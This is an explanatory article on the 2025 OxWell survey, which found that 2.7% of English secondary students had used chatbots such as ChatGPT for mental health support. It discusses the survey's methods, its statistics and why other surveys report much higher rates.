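# Teenagers in England and AI chatbots for mental health support: the 2025 OxWell survey of 24,132 students

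## What did the study ask, and what did it find?

In spring 2025, 24,132 students at secondary schools and colleges in England, most of them aged 11 to 18, reached the part of the OxWell survey about where they had found mental health support over the past year. Of these, 662 (2.7%) ticked a box for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which can hold open-ended text conversations on almost any subject. The figure comes from *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, by Hannah Okechukwu, Holly Bear, Mina Fazel and Emma Soneson of the University of Oxford's Department of Psychiatry, published in *npj Mental Health Research* on 27 October 2026.

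Okechukwu, an academic clinical fellow (a post that combines medical training with research), told the psychology news site PsyPost that news stories about young people who had come to harm while using chatbots heavily prompted the work. She also said that policymakers seemed to be struggling to keep pace with the technology and to have little evidence to go on (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). She wanted to know how many young people use chatbots for support, who they are, and whether the chatbot takes the place of other help.

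That last point matters because a chatbot could play different roles for a teenager in difficulty. Okechukwu and colleagues say it could be a sensible new way to look for help, a stopgap for someone with unmet clinical needs, or a harmful substitute for clinical care. They call their analyses exploratory, which in research usually means looking for patterns without a fixed hypothesis to test.

### General-purpose, therapy and companion chatbots

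A general-purpose chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a computer system trained on vast amounts of text to produce human-like replies. People can use the same chatbot for help with homework, recipes, computer code or poor sleep. Okechukwu and colleagues call these products "AI/LLM platforms".

Developers design therapy apps for mental health and usually market them that way. Older ones, such as Woebot and Wysa, relied largely on rules and scripted replies, so developers decided in advance most of what users could read. Newer ones often use language models too. A companion chatbot plays a character, and users carry on a friendship, romance or role-play with it. These categories overlap, since anyone can tell ChatGPT to act as a therapist or a friend.

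Researchers still find it useful to distinguish mental health apps from general-purpose chatbots. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, searched the Apple and Google app stores for "AI mental health" and found 13 apps. It then added ChatGPT, a general-purpose platform, to its review because young people often reported using it for support. It is also harder to know how a general-purpose product will respond to a distressed user. According to Okechukwu and colleagues, it is largely unclear how much clinical input, if any, went into these platforms, or whether their crisis features suit the people who need them.

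### The OxWell survey

The data come from the OxWell Student Survey, an online questionnaire about mental health, wellbeing and school life that students fill in during the school day. It grew out of a survey that public health practitioners in one English local authority used to better understand pupils' needs and behaviour, including self-harm. Schools there had been running that survey for over a decade, according to *Study protocol* (Mansfield, Puntis and colleagues, 2021). The Oxford team joined in 2019, and the University of Oxford reports five waves since then, with more than 120,000 responses from children and teenagers aged 9 to 18.

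For 2025 the team cut the questionnaire from about 45 minutes to about 15. *The OxWell Student Survey 2025*, by White, Patel and Fazel, reports that students still faced 73 to 90 questions, depending on their answers. Most schools ran the survey between 24 February and 28 March, and six ran it in April and May. The team collected no names, addresses or dates of birth. Students had to give their year group and answer three consent questions, but they could skip everything else, so the number of answers varies from one result to the next. Most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the team did not pick them at random.

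The chatbot study uses only the secondary school version, for Years 7 to 13. English schools group these years into key stages, and Okechukwu and colleagues compare students by key stage instead of by exact age:

- Key Stage 3 covers Years 7 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 14.
- Key Stage 4 covers Years 10 and 11, roughly ages 14 to 16, and ends with GCSE exams.
- Key Stage 5 covers Years 12 and 13, roughly ages 16 to 18, in a school sixth form or a further education college.

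OxWell also uses its own three categories of mental health support. Informal support comes from family and friends. Semi-formal support comes from school staff, charities and community organisations. Formal support comes from health and social care: a GP, a social worker, an accident and emergency department, or Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services (CAMHS), the NHS specialist service for under-18s.

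For the 2023 wave, White, Soneson and Fazel (2024), in *Networks of care for the modern adolescent*, analysed 18 kinds of support and classed helplines and websites as semi-formal. None of the 18 was an AI chatbot, so there is no 2023 figure to compare with the 2.7%. In 2025 digital support had its own heading, which included AI. Fazel and Patel report in *OxWell 2025* that 12% of students had used social media for support, 5% helplines, 4% official websites, 3% online communities and 3% AI (the 2.7%, rounded).

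### Four questions and their answers

Okechukwu and colleagues asked how common chatbot use was, how helpful users found it, whether users had wanted more support, and whether the chatbot replaced other help or added to it. For the first three questions, they also looked at which students were most likely to give each answer.

| Research question | Item in the questionnaire | Result |
|---|---|---|
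| How common is use? | A tick-box, "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)", in a list of sources of mental health support over the past year | 2.7% had used one (662 of 24,132) |
| How helpful did users find it? | "How helpful was the support?", with the options "Unhelpful", "Neither helpful nor unhelpful" and "Helpful" | 55.9% chose "Helpful" (324 of 580) |
| Did users want more support? | "would you have liked to access additional mental health support", over the last year, from any of a list of sources | 63.2% did (410 of 649) |
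| Did AI replace other help or supplement it? | The tick-boxes for all other sources of support | 92.1% had also used another source (610 of 662) |

The wording of these items limits what the percentages can mean. The tick-box names three general-purpose products but doesn't exclude others, so a student who used a companion chatbot or a therapy app that runs on a language model might reasonably have ticked it. It also doesn't record how often students used a chatbot for support, so a student who did so once is counted the same as one who did so every night. Because the denominator is everyone who reached this part of the questionnaire, a student who got there and left the box empty counts as a non-user. Other surveys, with different wording and framing, have put the share of young people using chatbots for support as high as one in four.

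Of the 580 users, 182 (31.4%) found the support neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 74 (12.8%) found it unhelpful. Another 82 users gave no rating. When Okechukwu and colleagues compared groups of students, they combined the neutral answers with "Unhelpful" in a single "not helpful" category.

Students counted as wanting more support if they gave any answer other than "No, I did not want additional support". The paper's term for this is perceived unmet need. It is based on the student's own judgement, not a clinical assessment, and it covers the whole year. A student who wanted a counsellor in October, tried ChatGPT in January and felt better would count among the 410, as would one who tried ChatGPT first and then wanted a person to talk to.

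The survey had no question about whether students had used a chatbot instead of other help. Okechukwu and colleagues inferred this from the other sources each user had ticked, and sorted users by the most formal kind of help they had used. Nearly half of the 662 users (305, or 46.1%) had used formal services. "Another source" is a broad category that includes a CAMHS clinician, a parent, and a social media account. Only 52 users had ticked nothing but AI, too few to analyse their characteristics.

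### How to read the statistics

OxWell is a cross-sectional survey, meaning that it records each student's answers at a single point in time. The team repeats the survey every year or two, but without names it cannot match a student's 2025 answers to their 2023 answers. Mansfield and colleagues accepted from the start that this design gives "only limited insight into causality".

Students with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were more likely to have used a chatbot for support. Distress may have led them to use one, chatbots may have made some of them feel worse, or something else, such as trouble at home, may have led to both the symptoms and the chatbot use. A questionnaire that students answer once can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time or run an experiment.

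A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well once chance is taken into account, since even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population it came from. The larger the group, the narrower the interval. For the 2.7%, a standard calculation that treats the students as independent random draws gives a narrow range of roughly 2.5% to 3%. But the interval allows only for chance. If the schools that took part differ from the rest of England, or if students misread the tick-box, the true figure could lie well outside that range, and surveying more students in the same way would not correct the error.

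Okechukwu and colleagues compare groups of students using adjusted odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. With 662 users and 23,470 non-users, the odds of having used a chatbot were about 1 to 35. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in the first group.

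"Adjusted" refers to the other differences between the groups. Students who have self-harmed are also more likely to be lonely, for instance, and a plain comparison would mix the two up. The authors therefore used logistic regression, a method that estimates the link between each characteristic and the outcome while holding the others constant. They put in ten characteristics:

- gender, key stage, ethnicity and whether students saw themselves as neurodivergent (autistic or with ADHD, for example);
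- symptoms of anxiety and depression, which they scored with a 25-item questionnaire called the RCADS-25, and whether the student had ever self-harmed;
- bullying, loneliness, going hungry at home, and a combined measure of parents' mental health and substance use.

Students who had ever self-harmed had 39% higher odds of having used a chatbot for support than otherwise similar students who had never self-harmed (adjusted odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.78). The whole interval lies above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The adjustment covers only ten factors measured in the survey, which do not include, for example, whether a student had their own phone or friends who already used ChatGPT.

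Some intervals are much wider. Among chatbot users, those who often went to bed hungry had 3.25 times the odds of wanting more support, but the interval runs from 1.06 to 12.28, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial difference to an enormous one. That analysis included only 601 students, few of whom often went to bed hungry.

Odds ratios are also easy to misread when the outcome is common. Chatbot use was rare, so an odds ratio of 1.39 means that use was nearly 1.39 times as frequent. Wanting more support was common among users, so the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in how frequent it was. The adjusted odds ratio for wanting more support was 2.12 for users who had self-harmed, compared with those who never had. If 55% of users who had never self-harmed wanted more support (an invented figure), their odds would be 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 2.12 gives odds of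 2.59, or 72%. The share wanting more support would then be about a third higher among users who had self-harmed, although the odds more than doubled.

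## Who was surveyed, and do they represent England's teenagers?

The 2025 survey included students at 49 secondary schools and colleges, 37 of which were in Oxfordshire or Merseyside. How far the 2.7% applies to England's teenagers depends on which of them did not see the question about AI and how different their answers would have been.

### From 36,169 log-ins to 24,132 students

36,169 students logged in. The researchers removed four institutions, which accounted for 103 of these students. Two were alternative provision, which teaches children who can't attend an ordinary school, often because a school has excluded them. The other two had taken part only minimally or irregularly. A further 3,964 students did not complete the three consent questions, which left 32,102.

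Those 3,964 made up 11% of the students who remained at that point. In the 2023 wave, only 3.5% declined after logging in, according to *Exploring the Relationship Between Public Social Media Accounts, Adolescent Mental Health*, an analysis of that year's data. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 2025 count includes everyone who left any of the three questions unanswered, some of whom may have closed the page without meaning to refuse.

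Of the 32,102 who consented, 24,132 (75.2%) reached the section that asked about AI, and the other 7,970 stopped before it. White and colleagues say that 1,291 of these had probably given up by the time the survey asked their age. The rest stopped between that point and the questions on support. The questionnaire opened with positively worded questions on wellbeing, and students also had to get through questions about their background, sleep and school life. Some probably ran out of time in the lesson, and others may have found the questions dull or upsetting.

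Boys were more likely than girls to stop answering the survey. Among students who gave their gender, boys made up 47.0% of those who consented but 44.7% of those in the chatbot analysis. The share of Black students fell from 6.6% to 5.8%. The mix of year groups hardly changed.

The remaining 24,132 students had a mean age of 14.0, excluding 317 who were over 18. Okechukwu and colleagues report that 50.7% were girls, 2.7% were trans or gender diverse, 0.8% were unsure of their gender and 1.0% preferred not to say. By ethnicity, 68.0% were White, 14.0% Asian, 6.7% of mixed or multiple ethnicity, 5.8% Black and 5.5% from another group.

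The sample skews young. Key Stage 3 covers three of the seven school years surveyed (43%), but its students made up 55.7% of the sample. This probably had little effect on the 2.7% estimate of chatbot use, since key stage was not among the characteristics the regression linked to use.

### How schools joined

The 49 institutions were 40 state secondary schools, two independent schools and seven further education colleges. Of the 32,102 students who consented, 54% were in Oxfordshire, 23% in Merseyside, and the rest in Berkshire, Buckinghamshire, Cheshire, Greater Manchester, Surrey and Wiltshire. No school in London, the Midlands, Yorkshire, the North East or the East of England took part.

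Local authorities (the councils responsible for local education) did most of the recruiting, inviting every school in their area. A multi-academy trust, which runs several state schools, and a group of further education colleges brought in others. Schools decided whether to join.

Only a small share of schools may have signed up. In the 2019 pilot, 36 of a potential 383 Oxfordshire schools (9%) took part. *Intersectional inequalities in childhood maltreatment and adolescent emotional problems in England* reports that researchers could not work out the rate for 2023 because local authorities had made the first contact with schools. Sign-up also varied between local authorities, depending on how each dealt with its schools, and Mansfield and colleagues warn that this variation can bias the sample.

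Such a bias could raise or lower the figure for chatbot use, and it is hard to tell which. A school that volunteers for a mental health survey may already have a counsellor and staff who notice distress, so its students might have less reason to ask ChatGPT. Or it may have volunteered because many of its students were struggling. *Patterns of help‐seeking for mental health problems in 1001 self‐identified neurodivergent adolescents*, another study of the 2023 wave, describes OxWell's approach as convenience sampling, which means recruiting whoever is available and willing.

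### How the survey's design affects the answers

Parents of students under 16 received information about the survey at least a week beforehand and could opt their child out. Students aged 16 and over decided for themselves. Mansfield and colleagues prefer this opt-out arrangement because surveys that require a parent's explicit permission often miss vulnerable children. That is an advantage in a study of teenagers who look for help, because some of them may not want a parent to know.

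Students also filled in the survey in class, which greatly raises participation. In 2019, when pupils answered at school, an estimated 85% of those invited took part. In 2020, during the first lockdown, pupils could answer from home or from school, and the estimate fell to 20%. The drawback of answering in class is that students have less privacy. Staff read out a script about anonymity in 2025, but a student sitting next to a friend may still hesitate to tick a box about mental health.

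The survey did not collect names, which should make students more candid but also makes false answers harder to catch. Each school had a single link to the survey, so the team could not tell whether a student had answered twice or ticked boxes as a joke. False answers especially distort the counts for answers that few students gave. If, hypothetically, 1% of the 24,132 students had ticked every box as a joke, they would account for 241 of the 662 students who reported using chatbots.

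The 15-minute questionnaire was shorter than the older one, so more students presumably finished it, but it left little room for questions about how they used chatbots.

The survey was available only in English. In January 2025, 19.2% of secondary pupils in England had a first language other than English, according to the Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics*. This figure does not measure fluency, and most of these pupils may read English well. But recent arrivals who struggle with English might have skipped or abandoned the survey, and they might also have had good reason to use a chatbot that replies in their own language.

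### How the sample compares with official figures

The sample's ethnic mix looks broadly similar to England's, although the published categories don't match. The Department for Education counts 37.8% of secondary pupils as belonging to an ethnic minority, meaning anyone who is not White British. In the chatbot study, 32.0% of students were not White. The official figure also includes White minorities, such as Irish and Polish pupils, so the real gap must be smaller than 5.8 percentage points.

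The schools were in noticeably better-off areas. White and colleagues used postcodes to sort the 49 institutions into fifths on the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which ranks small areas of England by income, employment, health and other measures. Their table covers all 32,102 consenting students.

| Area of the school or college | Institutions | Students | Share of students | Median share of pupils eligible for free school meals |
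|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 8 | 4,531 | 14% | 49.1% |
| Second fifth | 10 | 6,608 | 21% | 25.8% |
| Middle fifth | 5 | 2,559 | 8% | 8.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 10 | 7,161 | 22% | 13.2% |
| Least deprived fifth | 16 | 11,243 | 35% | 9.6% |

The last column covers only the 40 state secondary schools. More than half of the students (57%) attended a school or college in the two least deprived fifths of areas. But this measure is based on the school or college's postcode, and a school in a well-off area can draw pupils from poorer ones.

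Free school meals are a more direct guide, because eligibility depends on a family's income or benefits. At the state schools in OxWell, an average of 19.4% of pupils were eligible. White and colleagues compare this with the January 2024 national figure of 24.6%, which had risen to 25.7% by January 2025. Part of the gap arises because the national figure includes primary schools, and eligibility peaks in Year 6, the last year of primary school, before falling through the secondary years.

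Analysts often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, so that each student from an under-represented group counts as slightly more than one. Mansfield and colleagues expected OxWell analyses to use such weights, but the 2.7% is unweighted, and Okechukwu and colleagues mention no weights in their regressions.

Weighting for poverty would probably not have changed the overall figure much. If students eligible for free school meals were twice as likely as others to use a chatbot for support, raising their share of the sample from 19.4% to 25.7% would increase the overall figure from 2.7% to 2.9%.

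### How far off could the 2.7% be?

Error due to chance is the easiest to calculate. For a random sample, the standard error of a proportion p (its typical distance from the true value) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of people. Here p is 0.0274 and n is 24,132, which gives 0.00105, or about 0.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from about 2.5% to 3.0%.

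That calculation treats the students as 24,132 separate draws, when in fact they came in 49 groups. Students at the same school share teachers, friends and rules about phones, so their answers tend to resemble each other, and each extra student from the same school adds less information than a student from a new one. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, which *Characteristics and practices of school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* defines as the proportion of the total variability that lies between groups. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

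design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The average group has about 492 students. If the correlation were 0.01, the design effect would be about 5.9, and the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 5.9), running from about 2.2% to 3.2%. The estimate from 24,132 students would then be about as precise as one from 4,100 students sampled independently.

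The value of 0.01 is an assumption, but *School experiences and self‐harm in the OxWell study* (Nawaz, Ford and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough guide. It analysed self-harm at 67 schools in the 2023 wave. After adjustment for students' gender, mental health and experience of school, the remaining differences between schools work out at about 1% of the total variation on the model's scale. The correlation could well be smaller for something as rare as chatbot use.

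Nawaz and colleagues accounted for the grouping of students by school in their statistical model. The article on chatbots describes an ordinary logistic regression and does not mention this grouping. If the analysis ignored it, the confidence intervals around some of its odds ratios are probably too narrow, especially for characteristics that vary a lot between schools, such as ethnicity.

Dropout could have skewed the overall figure more than chance, but a large error would require the students who stopped early to differ greatly from those who carried on. If the 7,970 who stopped had used chatbots at twice the observed rate, there would be another 437 users, and the overall figure would be 3.4% (1,099 of 32,102). If none of them had used one, it would be 2.1%. The figure would reach 10% only if nearly a third of those who stopped had used chatbots, about twelve times the rate among those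 who carried on. Including the 3,964 students who did not complete the consent questions, also at twice the observed rate, would raise the 3.4% to 3.7%.

Students who reached the section but skipped its questions are a smaller problem. They count as non-users, so skipping can only lower the reported share of users. If a tenth of the 24,132 had skipped the whole list of online sources (another invented figure), the share among those who answered would be 3.0%. The regressions instead left out any student with a missing answer on one of the characteristics. This removed 1,473 students (6%) from the regression for chatbot use.

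The survey could also have missed pupils who were absent from school. In the spring term of 2025, pupils missed 8.7% of sessions at state secondary schools, according to the Department for Education's *Pupil attendance in schools* (2025). Across all state schools, the absence rate was 10.8% for pupils eligible for free school meals and 5.5% for other pupils.

Absent pupils are also more likely to be in distress. Fazel and Patel found that 9% of secondary students in OxWell had missed 16 or more days since September, compared with 18% of those with likely clinical anxiety or depression. Distressed students in the survey were more likely to use chatbots, so missing the absent pupils probably made the survey's figure for chatbot use slightly too low. But even if the absent 8.7% had used chatbots at three times the observed rate, including them would raise the figure only to about 3.2%. Pupils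 in alternative provision may differ more, but there were only 16,643 of them in state-funded schools in January 2025, out of 9 million pupils in England.

No comparable limit exists for the schools that did not take part. The 40 state schools in OxWell are about 1% of the 3,456 in England, and the survey collected no data on students in London or Birmingham. If 5% of students elsewhere had used chatbots for support, the national figure would be close to 5%, whatever students in Oxfordshire and Merseyside answered.

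Schools can differ widely. Nawaz and colleagues found that the share of students reporting self-harm ranged from 0% to 63% across schools, although most schools were much closer to the average of 22%. A different set of 49 schools could plausibly have produced a figure a percentage point or two away from 2.7%, but the choice of schools alone is unlikely to have hidden a rate several times as high.

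An error that large could more plausibly come from how students answered the question. Suppose that for every student who ticked the box, two others had told ChatGPT about a panic attack or a row at home but did not think of it as "mental health support". The true figure would then be about 8%, and a larger sample or a better choice of schools would not have revealed it.

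## Why 2.7%, when other surveys found one in eight, one in five or one in four?

Most other surveys of young people in Britain, North America and Australia found rates of AI use for emotional or mental health support between 12% and 29%, roughly four to eleven times OxWell's figure. These surveys differed from OxWell in the ages of respondents, the dates and the wording of the questions. Age and date explain a large part of the gap with the best-known American surveys, and wording could plausibly explain the rest, but the gap with the largest British survey is harder to explain.

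### The main surveys

The American figures come mainly from a team led by researchers at RAND, a research institute. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 through two panels that draw their members at random from US households. Respondents were told what generative AI was, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples, and asked whether they had sought advice or help from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous. One in eight had. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed another 1,009 people through one of those panels and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. Nearly one in five had sought advice or help.

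The figure of one in four comes from two British sources. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports it for nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales, whom the Fund surveyed for its yearly report on children and violence. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports the same share for the university's own students.

Two British surveys are useful because each measured the same people in two ways. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, asked children why they had talked to chatbots, and they could choose "seeking advice" or "emotional help or therapy". Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) covers the latest study by Cibyl, a student research company. The study gives one figure for AI tools and another for where students turned when struggling.

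The survey most similar to OxWell in design was an anonymous survey of 39,761 pupils in Ontario schools, described in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Okechukwu and colleagues also list EU Kids Online 2026, a survey of European children, among the estimates higher than their own.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Question | Period | Share of | Result |
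|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxWell | Feb–May 2025 | 24,132 students in England, mostly 11–18 | "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" in a list of sources of mental health support | Past year | All who reached the section | 2.7% |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,058 in the US, 12–21 | "Advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | Ever | Everyone | 13.1% |
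| Internet Matters | Apr–May 2025 | 1,000 in the UK, 9–17 | "Why did you want to chat with them?", with a list of reasons | Ever | The 638 who had used a chatbot | 23% advice; 3% emotional help or therapy |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Published Dec 2025 | Nearly 11,000 in England and Wales, 13–17 | AI chatbots, among forms of online mental health support | Past year | Everyone | 25% |
| University of Ottawa | May 2025–Mar 2026 | 39,761 in Ontario, grades 4–12 (about 9–18) | A chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships | Unspecified | Everyone | 21% |
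| McBain and colleagues, second survey | Nov 2025 | 1,009 in the US, 12–21 | Advice from a chatbot about mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | Everyone | 19.2% |
| Cibyl, in Wonkhe | 2026 | 4,637 UK students and recent graduates | An AI tool to help manage mental health; a chatbot as a place they turned to when struggling | Unspecified | Students and graduates | 33%; 18% |
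| University of Bath | Published Nov 2026 | 2,020 students at one university | Generative AI for mental health support | Past six months | Everyone | One in four |

Only the quoted words in the question column are verbatim. The others paraphrase the published descriptions.

### Age and date

Young adults use chatbots in this way more than children do. Before weighting, the users in the second American survey were 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 (10%), 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 (19%) and 78 of 315 aged 18 to 21 (25%). OxWell had few students over 18, and more than half of its sample was in Key Stage 3, so a lower figure is to be expected.

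Applying the American rates (10% for Key Stage 3, 18.5% for the two older key stages) to OxWell's mix of ages lowers the American figure from 19% to about 14%, which is still five times OxWell's 2.7%. Even the American 12- to 14-year-olds reported nearly four times as much use as OxWell's students, whose average age was 14.

The date matters more. Most OxWell schools took part in almost exactly the weeks when McBain and colleagues ran their first survey. They put use at 13.1% overall but at 22.2% among 18- to 21-year-olds, who made up 37% of the weighted sample. The rate for the under-18s follows by subtraction:

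(13.1 − 0.37 × 22.2) ÷ 0.63 = 7.8

So about 7.8% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had asked AI for this kind of advice by early 2025, compared with 2.7% in OxWell. The American survey had 911 respondents under 18, so with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 10%. Comparing similar ages in the same months reduces the gap from sevenfold to about threefold.

The two American papers give different dates for the first survey. The second paper places it in 2024 and describes the rise to 19.2% as taking one year. The first paper gives February and March 2025, dates that Okechukwu and colleagues also use. The first paper is probably more reliable about its own fieldwork, and its dates put only about eight and a half months between the two surveys.

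### Past year or ever

OxWell counted use in the past year, whereas the American researchers counted anyone who had ever asked a chatbot for help. This should make less difference than it would for an older technology, because much of teenagers' chatbot use was recent. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Internet Matters found that the share of UK children using it rose from 23% in 2023 to 43% in spring 2025.

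The American data also limit how much of the difference the recall period can explain. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, and presumably nearly all of them had also done so in the past year. If the proportion was similar among the under-18s, at least 5% of under-18s were past-year users (0.655 × 7.8). The recall period can therefore explain some of the remaining gap with OxWell, but about half of that gap would remain even if everyone who sought advice less often had stopped more than a year before the survey.

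This explanation hardly applies to the British surveys. The Youth Endowment Fund also counted use in the past year, and the Bath researchers counted only the past six months.

### A list of sources or a list of AI uses

Okechukwu and colleagues think the context of the question may have lowered their estimate. Many surveys start with AI and offer mental health support as one of several uses, whereas OxWell started with mental health support and offered AI as one of many sources, from information websites to specialist services. A student working down that list may tick the people who helped and forget a late-night exchange with ChatGPT, which they would be more likely to remember if they were already thinking about chatbots.

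Cibyl's study gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. According to Wonkhe, 33% of its respondents used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, but only 18% named a chatbot among the places they had turned to when struggling. The first figure is 1.8 times the second, and multiplying OxWell's 2.7% by 1.8 gives about 5%. That matches the lowest estimate for American under-18s after adjusting for the recall period. But the two Cibyl items differ in wording as well as setting, and nearly half of the respondents were over 25, so the ratio may not hold for schoolchildren.

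Two other results suggest that setting is not the main cause. Internet Matters asked about AI use and listed "emotional help or therapy" among the possible reasons for it. Only 3% of chatbot users chose that reason, although this setting should produce a high figure. The Youth Endowment Fund, like OxWell, reports chatbots as one of several forms of online mental health support, but its figure is 25%.

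### What counts as mental health support

Responses to the same Internet Matters question suggest that an answer's label greatly affects how many children choose it. Of the 638 children who had used a chatbot, 3% chose emotional help or therapy and 23% chose seeking advice, which is about 2% and 15% of all 1,000 children surveyed. The 2% is close to OxWell's figure and the 15% is close to the first American survey's. All three surveys took place between February and May 2025.

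The comparison is imperfect, because the children had asked for advice on what to wear as well as on mental health and sex. Some of the 15% were surely not in distress. But a girl who asks ChatGPT why her best friend has stopped speaking to her is seeking advice, and if she is sad at the time, the American question covers her too. She might well not call the exchange therapy or mental health support.

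A similar drop appears among the Bath students. One in four had used AI for mental health support, but only 8.6% saw it as a personal therapist or coach (Waterman, 2026, *One in four students use AI for mental health support*).

McBain and colleagues chose everyday words so that 12-year-olds would understand the question. OxWell's question requires more interpretation. A student has to count the conversation as mental health support and recognise the chatbot as an "AI/LLM platform", a term that may be unfamiliar to an 11-year-old. The examples also leave out My AI, which appears among a user's friends in Snapchat and which 31% of the children in the Internet Matters survey had used.

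The missing products probably matter less than the missing everyday words. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) covers a US survey by Surgo Health, in which 69% of the young people who sought support from AI used general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT or Claude. If that proportion held in England and OxWell missed everyone who used something else, its 2.7% would rise to about 4%.

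OxWell also produces low figures for help from people. White and colleagues found that in the 2023 wave, only 27.0% of students reported support from any of 18 sources, and 13.9% from a parent or carer. Even among students with elevated symptoms of depression and anxiety, only 42.7% reported any support. The question that year was whether they had "tried to ask for support for a mental health problem", and few teenagers would describe talking to their mother after a bad day that way.

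The questionnaire changed in 2025, and some of the answers changed sharply with it. Fewer than 1% of students reported support from a helpline in 2023, whereas Fazel and Patel give 5% for 2025. The new questions probably picked up students whom the old ones had missed, since a fivefold rise in helpline use in two years is hard to believe. Another change of wording could raise the figure for AI in the same way.

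### The Youth Endowment Fund's 25%

These differences don't fully explain the British figure of one in four. The Fund asked teenagers in England and Wales about the past year and describes what it measured as mental health support, yet its result is nine times OxWell's. If use varied with age as it does in the US, the Fund's age range of 13 to 17 would raise the figure by only about a tenth. The survey's focus on violence can't explain the gap either, since 23% of teenagers who had not been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for support.

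The Fund's survey also found higher use than OxWell of online sources that have nothing to do with AI. According to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 22% of teenagers in the Fund's survey had used mental health or wellbeing websites, 18% chat groups and forums, and 15% mental health apps. For OxWell in 2025, Fazel and Patel give 4% for official websites and 3% for online communities. The categories don't match exactly, but the Fund's figures are five or six times as high. Most of the ninefold gap for chatbots therefore probably reflects a general difference between the surveys, which would leave a factor of less than two for anything specific to AI.

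One such difference may be how much distress a teenager had to feel, and how much help they had to get, before answering yes. In the Fund's survey, 53% had used some form of online mental health support, but only 26% had symptoms suggesting high or very high levels of difficulty, so at least half of those who reported online support had milder difficulties or none. OxWell found the reverse in 2023, when 38% of students had elevated symptoms but only 27% reported support of any kind, online or in person. The two surveys measured symptoms with different questionnaires, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the Fund's survey seems to have counted light use that OxWell's students didn't report.

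The samples differ too. The Youth Endowment Fund's technical report, *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), covers quotas and weighting. Quotas set how many people of each kind take part. They can make a sample match the population on characteristics such as age and region, but they cannot ensure that the teenagers who fill each quota spend a typical amount of time online.

OxWell counts skipped questions as non-use, but this is a weaker explanation for the gap. Skipping would produce a fivefold gap for every source only if about four in five students had skipped the whole list.

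### Sampling and identity checks

Neither the school setting nor the pupils' young age can by itself explain OxWell's 2.7%. The Ontario pupils also answered anonymously through their schools, and some were only about nine years old, yet 8,408 of the 39,761 (21%) had used a chatbot for their feelings or for relationship advice. The question about relationships probably brought in pupils with ordinary worries.

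Low response rates are a bigger worry in other surveys, especially the one at Bath, where only 9.1% of invited students took part. A survey about AI and mental health may appeal most to people who have used AI for mental health support. If, for illustration, users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, the true share at Bath would be 14% instead of 25%. The American surveys leave less room for this kind of error, because about half of those contacted responded to the first and 58% to the second.

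Some survey respondents may also not be real people. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, a review by Bodner, Lim and colleagues of surveys of all ages from around the world, cites research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30% to 50% of the responses to some online surveys. In the review, surveys that verified respondents' identities found that 19% on average used AI for mental health support, compared with 35.8% in surveys that did not verify identities or gave no details.

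The difference may be even larger than those averages suggest. The five verified surveys in the review gave 5%, 12%, 15%, 16% and 47%, but the 47% came from only 107 people. Without that result, the average would be 12%. The survey that gave 12% was a national survey of US teenagers aged 13 to 17, which Common Sense Media commissioned in April and May 2025. Surveys that check identities may also recruit more carefully and word their questions differently, so bots may not explain the whole difference.

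### The 27% average

Bodner and colleagues cite published estimates that between 3% and 70% of AI users use it for mental health support. They searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed in August 2025 and again in April 2026, kept 19 records, and calculated a weighted average of 27% (30% unweighted). They say an exact estimate is impossible because surveys define mental health support differently or not at all.

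The review mixes denominators. It presents 27% as a share of AI users but includes the 13.1% from the first American survey, which is a share of all young people. The 3% at the bottom of the range appears to come from an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which 2.9% of conversations were emotional. That is a share of conversations, not of people. Someone who has 97 conversations with Claude about code and three about loneliness uses AI for emotional support, but only 3% of their conversations are emotional. The denominator is also unclear for the Surgo Health survey, which MindSite News reports as one in eight "youth" in its headline but as about 12% of "all users" in the article.

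The review also tends to use higher figures when a survey reports more than one. For Internet Matters, it used the 23% who sought advice, not the 3% who wanted emotional help or therapy. It also lists 16% of the children as wanting a friend, but Internet Matters reports that figure only for vulnerable children, such as those who receive special educational needs support.

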